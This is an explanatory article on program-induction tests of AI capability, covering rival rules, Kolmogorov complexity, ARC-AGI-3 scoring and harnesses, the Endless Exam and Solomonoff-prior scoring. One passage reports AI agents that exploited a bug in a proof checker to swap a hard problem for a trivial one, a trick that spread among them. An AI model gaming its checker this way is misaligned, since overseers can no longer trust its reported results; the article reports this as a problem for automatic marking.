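# Program induction tests of AI capability: scoring hidden-function problems without a human ceiling

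## Hidden functions, finite examples and what a ceiling is

Program induction is the task of inferring a program from examples of its behaviour. The solver sees a few inputs and the program's output for each, but not the code. Researchers also call the task inductive program synthesis or programming by example. Its best-known application is FlashFill in Microsoft Excel, which completes a column after the user fills in the first few cells as examples.

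AI researchers also use program induction to test how capable a system is, because a computer can produce both the questions and the answers. A generator, meaning a procedure that produces test items automatically, can write a program of any length, run it and keep the output as the answer key, as many times as needed. Most other tests need people to write the questions and supply the answers, and AI systems now reach the top of such tests soon after publication. Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A test that a computer writes and marks might keep measuring capability even when the problems are too hard for people to follow. However, a finite set of examples always fits many different programs, which is a problem for these tests.

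### The program, or just the next output

*Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) describes the usual set-up. The solver receives some inputs with their outputs and chooses a program, in some programming language, that reproduces every output. The examiner then runs that program on held-out inputs, which the solver never saw, and marks it correct if its outputs match those of the hidden function, the program that generated the examples. Number series problems are a special case in which the inputs are positions in the series. Data compression is another, in which the program takes no input and only has to print the data.

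Some tests show the solver the examples and a new input and ask only for the output, not the rule. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Li and colleagues call finding a function and then applying it "induction", and predicting the output directly "transduction". The choice affects what a test measures. They trained both kinds of model on the same problems with the same architecture. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that the program-writers were strong at precise computation and at combining several concepts, while the direct predictors were strong on "fuzzier perceptual concepts". The format can also change how systems rank, even on identical puzzles. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), the type of model that led at direct prediction came second, with 52.3% against 59%, when the models had to write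 programs from a few examples. Another type rose from 0.0% to 16.1%.

### What "1, 2, 4" leaves open

Several rules fit the series 1, 2, 4. Doubling each number gives 8 as the next term. Adding 1, then 2, then 3 gives 7. Repeating the block 1, 2, 4 gives 1. If the hidden function is doubling, the other two are rival rules, which fit every example shown but disagree with the hidden function elsewhere.

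In fact any next number at all has a rule behind it, and polynomial interpolation shows how to write one down. Through any k points with different inputs there passes exactly one polynomial of degree k − 1 or less. Count positions from zero, so that the series has the value 1 at n = 0, 2 at n = 1 and 4 at n = 2, and choose any number v you like for n = 3. The polynomial

p(n) = (n² + n + 2)/2 + (v − 7) · n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6

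gives 1, 2, 4 and then v. Its second term vanishes at the three shown positions and equals v − 7 at n = 3, where the first term equals 7. With v = 7 this is the rule that adds 1, 2, 3. With v = 1,000 the series runs 1, 2, 4, 1000. A fourth example does not settle the matter either: with v = 8 the polynomial continues 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, and so parts company with doubling one step later. *Energy, Entropy, Information, and Intelligence* (2012) plays the same trick on the intelligence-test favourite 2, 4, 6, 8, for which a fourth-degree polynomial gives 34 as the next number. A candidate who writes 34 fails.

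Finitely many examples are consistent with many programs that disagree on other inputs, a problem called underdetermination. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, conclude that recovering a hidden function requires a prior and an input distribution as well as examples. The prior weights programs by how plausible they are before any examples are seen, and the input distribution determines on which inputs agreement with the hidden function counts. An examiner who states neither still chooses both through the generator and the held-out inputs. Marking is also difficult because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they agree on all inputs. If a submitted program looks nothing like the hidden function, the examiner can, in general, only test it on a sample of inputs.

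Rival rules also turn up outside textbook puzzles. One string-editing task used in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) asks for a program that turns "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" into "State: Minnesota". A program that takes the second word and cuts it off at the bracket passes that example, but it turns "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)" into "State: New". In Li and Ellis's tests on text-editing problems, their larger model generated a correct program 88% of the time, but the program it returned passed all the held-out inputs only 82% of the time. The six-point gap comes from problems where the model generated a correct program but returned a rival rule that fitted the examples just as well.

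### Short programs and good predictions

The usual solution is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest rule that fits. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter object that the razor is too vague to use formally, and that two people who interpret it identically may still continue a sequence differently because their past experience differs. Algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures information by program size, measures simplicity by length. A program's description length is the number of bits needed to write it in a given language. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a given reference machine, which is the language or computer used for the measurement.

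Python illustrates this roughly. With n counting from zero, `2**n` produces the doubling series in four characters. The repeating block 1, 2, 4 seems to need more, since `(1,2,4)[n%3]` takes twelve. But the powers of two leave the remainders 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 4 when divided by 7, so `2**n%7` produces the same series in six. Anyone who had recorded twelve as the complexity of the repeating rule would have given a figure twice the length of this shorter program, and nothing in the longer one would have revealed the error.

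Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in nearly the same sense, as Vitányi (2020) explains in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*. A computer can run every program up to roughly the length of the data for a limited number of steps, take the length of the shortest one that has printed the data as its estimate, and then allow more steps. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches the true value. No algorithm can tell when this has happened, because a shorter program may still be running and there is no general way to decide whether it will ever halt. No computable estimate converges to the true value from below, either.

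The proof is by contradiction. If an algorithm could compute the complexity of any string, a small program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity is at least m. That program would need to contain only the number m, which takes about log m bits, plus a fixed overhead. For large m this is far less than m, so the string would have a description shorter than its own complexity, which is impossible. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports a related result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that a formal theory whose theorems are all true cannot prove that a string is more complex than the theory itself, give or take a constant. A test generator records the length of its own program, but in general nobody can be sure that no shorter program does the same thing, so a difficulty label in bits is an upper bound.

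A counting argument partly explains why short programs should predict well. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so together they can print fewer than 2^m different strings. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that, as a result, at least a fraction 1 − 2^(−c) of n-bit strings have complexity n − c or more. If a hundred bits came from coin tosses, the chance that some program under 80 bits prints them is less than one in a million, so when somebody does find such a program, luck is a poor explanation. The argument makes it likely that the data so far have a structure, but it doesn't show whether that structure will continue.

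A bound that Chan and Cotterell adapt from learning theory does reach unseen inputs. Draw N inputs at random and suppose a program with prior weight p agrees with the hidden function on all of them. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such program errs on at most a fraction

(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N

of further inputs from the same source. Now give a program of l bits the weight 2^(−l), as Solomonoff's universal prior does. With 200 examples and δ = 0.05, a 20-bit program that fits them all errs on at most 8% of new inputs. For a 200-bit program the guarantee is 71%, which is hardly a guarantee at all. Short programs earn the better bound because there are few of them, so it is harder for a bad one to slip through.

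Two things limit what a tester can conclude from this. The bound holds for any weighting fixed in advance, so it gives shortness no special status. In a language with a built-in command for repeating a block, the repeating rule would be favoured. The bound also assumes that the examples and the new inputs are drawn at random from the same distribution, which suits a test with held-out inputs better than a number series, where the next term always comes after the ones shown. It would be no help for "1, 2, 4" anyway, because with three examples and the same δ, the formula exceeds 100% for any program at least one bit long.

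### Three ceilings

People who say that a test has a ceiling can mean quite different things by it.

A comparison ceiling arises when human performance is the maximum score. A system that outperforms people then gets the same score as one that matches them. This is a current issue for ARC-AGI, a well-known family of grid puzzles with scores tied to human performance. The maximum also depends on which people are tested. *A2RBench* (2026) had five computer science doctoral students, five computer science undergraduates and five undergraduates from other subjects attempt 108 abstract-reasoning tasks with no time limit, and it warns against reading the result as "a single universal human level".

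A comprehension ceiling arises when people can no longer write or check the test items. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call this the post-comprehension regime. They point to mathematics, where in about five years the standard tests went from grade-school arithmetic to research questions that take experts days. Each generation of tests cost more to write and saturated faster. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) raises the same worry in economic terms, arguing that AI progress uses up test items and that the human judgment needed to replace them is scarce and undervalued.

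Comparison and comprehension ceilings are both human ceilings, and a generator with automatic marking largely removes them, though perhaps not completely. Marro and colleagues note that someone still has to understand how the automatic tools behave and confirm that the questions are well specified.

An ambiguity ceiling is the limit on any solver's expected score, human or not, when the examples fit more than one function. Suppose that, among a generator's items that begin 1, 2, 4, half come from doubling, 30% from adding 1, 2, 3, and 20% from repeating the block. A perfect reasoner who knows these proportions answers 8 every time and is right half the time, which no extra intelligence could improve. In general, the best expected score on an item equals the probability of the likeliest output given the examples, and the ceiling for the whole test is the average of that figure over its items.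 More examples usually raise the ceiling, and so does choosing examples on which the likely functions give different outputs. A solver who does not know the proportions will do worse. In a test meant to go beyond human ability, people may mistake ambiguous items for hard ones. Marro and colleagues list this inability to distinguish a real challenge from a badly posed question among the marks of the post-comprehension regime.

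### Easy to make, hard to solve

Items written by a machine can still be too hard for a machine to solve. The generator only has to run a program it already has, but the solver has to work backwards from the outputs, searching through an enormous number of candidate programs.

Cryptography provides the extreme case. A pseudorandom function family is a collection of functions, each picked out by a secret key, whose outputs no efficient procedure can tell from random ones. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* emphasizes that each function has a short description, and that anyone who has the description can evaluate the function quickly. A 128-bit key selects one function out of 2^128. A modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it, since each one-bit output rules out about half of the remaining keys. Yet *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model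 in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains why no efficient learner can exist, even one that chooses its own inputs. A learner that succeeded on these functions would fail on truly random ones, so it could be used to tell the two apart, which by definition no efficient procedure can do. The argument rests on the standard assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

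The difficulty of hidden-function items has no obvious upper limit, and marking stays easy because the examiner only has to run the proposed program on held-out inputs. But that alone doesn't make the items a good scale. A test built from pseudorandom functions would never saturate, but it couldn't distinguish between systems, since none would do better than guessing. A useful generator needs items at many intermediate levels of difficulty, and program length is an unreliable guide to difficulty. Li and Ellis measured how much computation their trained model needed for each problem and found that program size predicted it poorly. The best predictor was how low a probability the model assigned to the right program after seeing the examples, which depends on the model as well as the problem.

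A score on hard induction items could partly reflect how much computing time the solver had. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) remarks that trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually work without requiring much intelligence.

### The proposal to measure beyond the human level

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make the most prominent recent case for tests of this kind in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers about how AI might develop from roughly human-level general intelligence to superintelligence. They expect comparisons with people to stop being informative once systems are well past human level, and they expect the same of tests that measure how well a system predicts human-written text. Among the replacements they suggest are contests between AI systems, like those that already rank chess engines,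 tests that AI systems set for one another, and general compression benchmarks such as SuperARC, which generates tasks at graded levels of Kolmogorov complexity. Because the difficulty comes from algorithmic information theory and not from human data, they write, such frameworks "could provide a pathway towards unbounded, saturation-resistant testbeds".

Legg and Hutter both co-wrote the report, and the idea is older than the report. José Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2014) recounts how an earlier attempt to build intelligence tests on algorithmic information theory lost momentum in 2003, at least for testing machines, after it turned out that very simple programs could pass IQ tests.

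The proposal is right to say "could". Basing difficulty on program length deals with the human ceilings but not the ambiguity ceiling, and the complexity levels are upper bounds. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to design a finite, practical test of general superhuman intelligence. They also worry about automatic marking, which program induction tests rely on. In one case study they describe, a group of AI agents that was supposed to prove mathematical conjectures found a bug in the proof checker that let them swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group.

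Three questions help show whether a particular test avoids these problems. How much credit does a solver get for a rival rule, or for a next output that only a rival rule would give? If the scoring favours short programs, what justifies that preference, and would the ranking change with a different reference machine? Could contamination have raised a system's score, because its training included the items, their templates or the generator itself? Fresh items do not rule this out, because a system that has learned which rules a generator tends to use can guess well on "1, 2, 4" without being any better at induction.

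## ARC-AGI and the Endless Exam: scores tied to human performance

The best-known program induction test began in 2019, when the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Only the finished grid is scored, so the solver never has to state the rule. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and he gave every task its own rule so that a system could not succeed by recalling old ones.

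The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) covers the history of the series. It was published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests and their prize competitions. Tasks in the first version use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and their rules involve only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but required longer chains of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

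### Rules that people find natural

A few pairs of grids, like the sequence "1, 2, 4", fit endlessly many rules. ARC-AGI relies on people to choose among them, rather than on a stated prior or extra credit for short programs. The designers write each task by hand with one rule in mind, and for ARC-AGI-2 they had more than 400 untrained people attempt the tasks to make sure that every one was solvable. If strangers arrive at the grid the designer intended, the rule evidently stands out to people. This is a reasonable way to choose a rule if the aim is to measure human-like intelligence, but a system with a different sense of what is simple gets no credit for an equally short rule that people would not think of.

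Extra attempts also help. Chollet's original rules gave the solver three tries at each output grid, and the later ARC Prize competitions have allowed two. With the imaginary generator that favours doubling, a perfect reasoner who sees 1, 2, 4 and has one attempt answers 8 and is right half the time. With a second attempt, it can also answer 7 and is right 80% of the time, because the rule of adding 1, 2, 3 accounts for another 30% of the items.

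The grid puzzles remained difficult for several years. In the first public competition, in 2020, the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted. The winning entry in 2024 scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks using test-time training, in which a model keeps learning during the test. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% in 2025. The foundation announced the 2026 results on December 4, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. The foundation had already concluded that ARC-like puzzles were well represented in the training of frontier models, which makes the later scores harder to interpret.

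### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine mechanics from earlier levels.

This is still program induction, but the hidden function is now the set of rules for how the screen changes after each action, and the condition for winning. The player also chooses the inputs, so playing can show that a rival rule is wrong, but this uses up moves. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes a case from LS20, a game in which the player carries a symbol to a goal and has to refuel on the way. One AI agent assumed that it could reuse refuelling stations, although each works only once. It had no tool to stop a plan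 at the first wrong prediction, and it carried on for 42 actions after the game first contradicted its model, returned to a spent station and ran out of energy.

The foundation set up a game studio to design the games by hand, and it rejected games that random play could win too easily. The designers also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This check is lenient, because a program that solves both games also solves each of them, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest solution to either. If the separate solutions were already as short as possible, the saving would reach 50% only when the same program was a shortest solution to both games. Real solutions are rarely the shortest possible, so the check may flag more pairs in practice.

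Human testing again decided which games went into ARC-AGI-3. The foundation recruited 486 members of the public, paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished, and recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 is based on this rule, so it does not mean that a typical person would finish every game.

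### Ten actions against a hundred

For each level, the foundation counts the actions that a system takes before finishing. Reasoning and tool calls that leave the game unchanged cost nothing. If a is the system's count and h is the human baseline, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and a system takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so the system scores 1% for the level instead of the 10% a plain ratio would give. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% instead of 50%. The foundation squares the ratio to spread out the scores of systems that all finish a level but with very different efficiency.

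An official run would never reach 100 actions in this example. Testing a frontier model costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the foundation stops a run once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level, which is 50 here. The system then scores zero for that level and all later ones, because it has to complete the levels in order.

The 1.15 in the formula limits the reward for beating people. The foundation gives the example of a level that takes people 20 actions and that a system finishes in 2 by using an exploit. Without the limit, that level's ratio of 10 would outweigh the rest of the game. Later levels also carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, the levels count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score. A further cap limits the score for the whole game to the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that finishes only the first four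 can get no more than 10/15, or about 67%, however few actions it uses. The total score is the average over all games and cannot exceed 100%.

The baseline h comes from people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. The foundation ranks them by action count and uses the middle count, or the higher of the middle two. It leaves out people who gave up, so the comparison is with a typical successful player. The study involved about 500 people, but the baseline draws on at most ten per game, and on as few as two for the last levels of the hardest games.

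### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best of the four frontier models on the official leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Their successors, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. On September 3, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

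The two set-ups differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory and tools. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need in later turns. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for the purpose. Both figures come from the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation does not publish. Later models show similar gaps.

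| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |

Many reports compare GPT-6.2 Astra's 99.9%, which it scored with its adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still an enormous jump from Sol's score. The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. Astra's score with its adapter is the highest of all, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%.

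Memory seems to account for much of the gap. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, reported that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations roughly tripled GPT-5.6's score. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when the foundation set its reasoning effort to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

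It is unclear which figure deserves more weight. A person playing these games remembers their own reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning gives it a handicap that human players didn't have. But the standard harness treats all providers alike, and the foundation argues that a truly general system should cope with it. The foundation now reports both figures.

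When people write a harness with the games in mind, the score partly reflects the programmer's intelligence. Before launch, the foundation asked outside researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, the same model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

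Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, is the most relevant here because it turns program induction into an explicit procedure. The model writes its theory of the game as a program, and the harness replays the whole history of play to find any step the program gets wrong. The model can then use the program to search for a plan without using any actions in the game. When the model carries out the plan, the harness stops it at the program's first wrong prediction. On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness that already let it run code and keep notes.

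To test how much the programs contributed, Claude Opus 4.8 was made to play the ten hardest public games while describing the rules in prose rather than writing them as programs. Its score fell from 72.9% to 58.8%. On one level, where pieces had to fit together without overlapping, it took 1,219 actions with prose and 279 with programs. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the foundation does not accept scores on them as a measure of progress. Still, the comparison holds the model and the games fixed, so it is decent evidence that writing the hidden function as code helps a system act on it.

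### Past the typical player

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. It used 51.7% fewer per level on average, but the scale can reflect almost none of this advantage.

Suppose one system finishes every level of a game in the same number of actions as the human, and another needs half as many. The second system's ratio of human actions to its own is 2 on each level. The formula caps this ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives 1.32, although the foundation describes the maximum score for a level as 115%. Either way, the game's score is capped at 100%, so both systems score 100%. The faster system would still score 100% if it took twice as many actions as the human on the first level, because its surplus on the other levels would make up the loss.

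Once a system outperforms the typical player, its score depends mostly on its worst games. Astra scored 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort. It lost points in games where it failed a level or played too slowly to make up the loss, and those lost points don't measure how far ahead of people it was in the other games. The test reached this comparison ceiling a little over five months after release.

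Removing the caps would help only for a while. Every level has a minimum number of actions needed to solve it, and a system that matched this minimum on its first try could not improve any further. Human testing sets another limit, because the foundation sends a game back to its designer if fewer than two people finish it. This keeps games that are too hard for people out of the test, whatever the scoring formula.

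The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, even on games that AI could finish. It reports that frontier systems show something closer to an on-off pattern, and generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's mechanics. The foundation does not regard Astra as a human-level general intelligence, partly because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

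### People as a reference point

A test can compare solvers with people without making human performance the maximum score. In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) used 100 functions that operate on lists of whole numbers. Psychologists had already measured human performance on these functions. One such function might drop repeated numbers and sort the rest from largest to smallest. Each function has eleven trials, in which the solver predicts the output for a new list after seeing all the earlier examples.

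In hypothesis search, a language model writes 64 guesses at the rule in plain English and condenses them to eight. It then turns each into several Python programs and revises any that fail on the examples, which can take 257 calls to the model for one task. The method solved more functions as the number of examples rose, in much the same way as people did. GPT-4o and Codex, two older OpenAI models, did worse when they had to write a program straight away. Hypothesis search solved 62.0% of trials. The maximum score was 100% of trials, not the human result, so a better system could have scored higher.

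When several programs fitted the examples equally well, Parab and colleagues ran all of them on the new list and averaged the results. For example, if three programs were tied after "1, 2, 4" (doubling, adding 1 then 2 then 3, and repeating the block) and doubling were correct, the solver would get a third of a point. The original method returned only the first of the tied programs, so the score would have depended on which one happened to come first.

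One new list per trial is a weak check, however. The method still produced the right output in 37.0% of the trials where neither the 64 guesses nor the eight summaries contained the right rule. Parab and colleagues take this as a sign that the programming step can make up for earlier mistakes. Some of these programs may have captured the rule, but others may have followed a different rule that gave the same output on that one list.

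### Constructions with no hidden answer

*The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) removes both the human maximum and the hidden function. The exam, released in September 2026, consists of 69 problems from fourteen families. In each, the system must construct a mathematical object that obeys stated rules and is as large, or sometimes as small, as possible. Zhang was motivated partly by benchmark saturation, citing Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and a 2026 study by Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks.

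One problem is to build a network with as many points as possible, in which each point has links to at most four others and no two points are more than five links apart. The best published network has 364 points. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra produced one with 203. A program checks the links and distances, counts the points and divides, so Astra scores 203/364, or about 0.56. In general the score for a valid object of size a, measured against a reference of size h, is

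r = a/h when larger is better, and r = h/a when smaller is better.

An invalid object scores zero, and there is no upper limit on r. The overall score is 100 times the average over the 69 problems, so matching the reference on every problem would give 100.

For 30 problems, the reference is the best published construction. For the other 39, Zhang wrote algorithms to produce the reference, and these baselines may be weaker than published constructions. This difference greatly affects the results, which the table gives for three models at high reasoning effort, with the average of r in the last two columns.

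| Model | Overall score | 30 published records | 39 baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.90 | 0.76 | 1.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra with tools | 143.16 | 0.998 | 1.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.81 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with tools | 180.06 | 0.985 | 2.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.85 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with tools | 119.35 | 0.961 | 1.37 |

With code execution, web access, and a limit of two hours per problem, Astra matched 29 of the 30 published records, and Opus 5.5 and Luna matched 23 each. No model surpassed a record, with or without these tools. Every score above 1 therefore comes from the baselines, and Opus 5.5's overall score of 180 does not mean it has surpassed human mathematics.

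Matching a record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system with web access can look up the published construction. On the published records, the exam resists contamination only for scores above 1, which require a better construction than anyone has found. No system has yet scored above 1 on these records.

Without a cap, a single problem can also distort the overall score. One of the baseline problems is to find as many strings of 64 symbols as possible such that any three of them differ from one another at some position. Astra with tools found 177,147 strings, nine times the baseline. That answer adds 13 points to its overall score, as much as matching the reference on nine problems. Opus 5.5 leads Astra mainly because of this problem and one other family, while Astra is ahead on the published records. ARC-AGI-3 uses caps to prevent this kind of distortion. Zhang leaves scores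 uncapped so that they can record how large an improvement is, but beating a weak reference can then count for more than a real advance.

Nor is the score for any one problem literally endless, since each has a best possible answer. For 64 of the problems mathematicians have proved a limit b that no construction can pass, and Zhang also measures how much of the distance from the reference to that limit a system has covered:

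gap closed = ln(a/h) / ln(b/h) when larger is better.

With tools, the averages were 7.5% for Opus 5.5, 6.3% for Astra and 4.7% for Luna. These scores suggest plenty of room for improvement, but nobody knows how much, because the true optimum may be far below the proved limit. If the problems become easy, the same rules can produce harder ones at larger sizes. On networks with at most three links per point, Astra's average fell to 0.30 when the permitted distance rose to ten links. But as such problems go further beyond what mathematicians have studied, the scale will presumably depend more on baselines like Zhang's.

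### What the hidden rule was for

Without a hidden function, there are no rival rules, so nobody has to decide which continuation is natural. The problem statement defines exactly what counts as better, which removes the ambiguity ceiling. Two systems can submit completely different networks, and the checker can score both fairly without knowing the best answer or favoring one kind of network.

But the problem statement also contains all the rules, so the system has nothing to infer from examples. A good score reflects mathematical knowledge, skill at construction and, in some families, plain search. When Zhang ran the baseline algorithms for 600 seconds instead of 10, results improved by less than 10% in eight families and by more in one geometric family. A system could do very well on these problems and still be poor at working out what the keys do in an unfamiliar game.

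An examiner can keep the induction and still score answers like constructions by supplying a body of data and asking for the shortest program that prints it. Running the program shows whether it is valid, and a shorter valid program always scores higher, even when nobody knows the shortest. To shorten the program, the system has to find a pattern in the data. The examiner no longer needs people to say which pattern is natural, but does need a reason to think that the shortest program will also predict further data well.

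## Solomonoff's universal prior as a scoring rule

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that keeps every program that fits the data but favours short ones, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. These weights make up the universal prior. An examiner could use them to decide how much credit to give each continuation of "1, 2, 4", replacing human judgment about which rule is natural with a formula. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the formula should be used this way.

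### Coin tosses as programs

Take a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program, and toss a coin to decide each bit that it reads. A particular program of l bits then comes up with probability 2^(−l). The universal prior of a series x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes it as

λ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

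where the sum covers the programs p that make U print x, whatever they print afterwards, and ℓ(p) is a program's length in bits. A program counts only if U needs all of its bits to print x, so that nothing counts twice. The probability that the next symbol is a is then

λ(a | x) = λ(xa) / λ(x)

which is the share of the weight behind x that belongs to programs that go on to print a.

Suppose a sequence begins 1, 2, 4 and, for now, that only three programs in some language print it. With invented lengths, the program that doubles takes 8 bits, the one that adds 1, then 2, then 3 takes 9 bits, and the one that repeats the block takes 12 bits. Of the 4,096 strings of 12 bits, 16 begin with the doubling program, 8 begin with the adding program, and one is the repeating program. So 25 strings print 1, 2, 4, and 16 of them continue with 8, which gives 8 a probability of 16/25, or 0.64. The probability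 is 0.32 for 7 and 0.04 for 1.

The full sum includes infinitely many other programs, but most of them have little weight. A polynomial that continues the series with an arbitrary number has to contain that number. Writing down 1,000 takes about ten bits, so a rule that gives 1, 2, 4, 1000 has roughly a thousandth of the weight of a similar rule with no number to store. The weights of different programs that give the same continuation add up, so a second 12-bit program that repeated the block would raise the probability of 1 from 0.04 to 0.08.

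No computer can calculate the prior exactly, for the same reason that none can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one before normalization.

### Marking the answers to "1, 2, 4"

Even if a generator draws its hidden functions with these probabilities, so that doubling is the function for 64% of the items that begin 1, 2, 4, the examiner still has to choose a scoring rule.

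Under exact match, only the hidden function's next output earns a point. An ideal reasoner who knows the generator would always answer 8 and score 0.64 on average, which is this item's ambiguity ceiling. A reasoner who gave each answer as often as its probability, including 7 on 32% of the items, would average only 0.64² + 0.32² + 0.04², or about 0.51.

If an examiner finds this unfair and instead gives a point to any rule that fits the examples, everyone who can write down a polynomial will get full marks. Whatever number is chosen to follow 1, 2, 4, some polynomial produces that sequence.

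Under the logarithmic score, the solver states a probability for each possible next output and loses log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability it gave to the output that occurs. The loss is one bit when q is one half, zero when q is 1, and infinite when q is 0, as happens when the solver is certain of a wrong answer. A solver minimises its expected loss by stating its actual probabilities. The table compares four forecasts. For exact match, the solver's answer is the number it considers most likely.

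| Forecast for 8, 7 and 1 | Exact match | Any fitting rule | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64, 0.32, 0.04 (ideal) | 0.64 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.64 | 1 | 2.41 |
| 0.32, 0.64, 0.04 | 0.32 | 1 | 1.44 |
| One third each | 0.33 | 1 | 1.58 |

Exact match gives the same score to the ideal reasoner and the overconfident one in the second row. The logarithmic score ranks the overconfident reasoner last, below a solver who has no idea which of the three rules is right. It also penalizes the solver in the third row less harshly than exact match does, because that solver ranks 7 above 8 but still gives 8 a decent chance.

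The ideal reasoner loses 1.12 bits because the item is ambiguous, and no scoring rule can change that. But an examiner who knows the generator can calculate this loss and subtract it. The remainder measures the solver's shortcomings and is zero for a perfect forecast, however ambiguous the item. This is an advantage over exact match, where a score of 0.64 could come from a perfect reasoner on an ambiguous item or a mediocre one on a clear item.

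The examiner can also score answers without a hidden function by giving each one credit equal to its universal prior probability, so that 8 always earns 0.64 and 7 always earns 0.32. Under this simplicity-weighted scoring, the credit depends entirely on program lengths.

### One bit reverses the ranking

Another language might have a built-in command for running totals, so that adding 1, 2, 3 takes 8 bits and doubling takes 9. Then 7 has probability 0.64 and 8 has 0.32. If Ann answers 8 and Bob answers 7, the same answers give Ann twice Bob's score in the first language and half his score in the second. Exact-match scores would not change as long as the generator stayed the same. If the generator switched languages as well, the first and third forecasts in the table would trade places.

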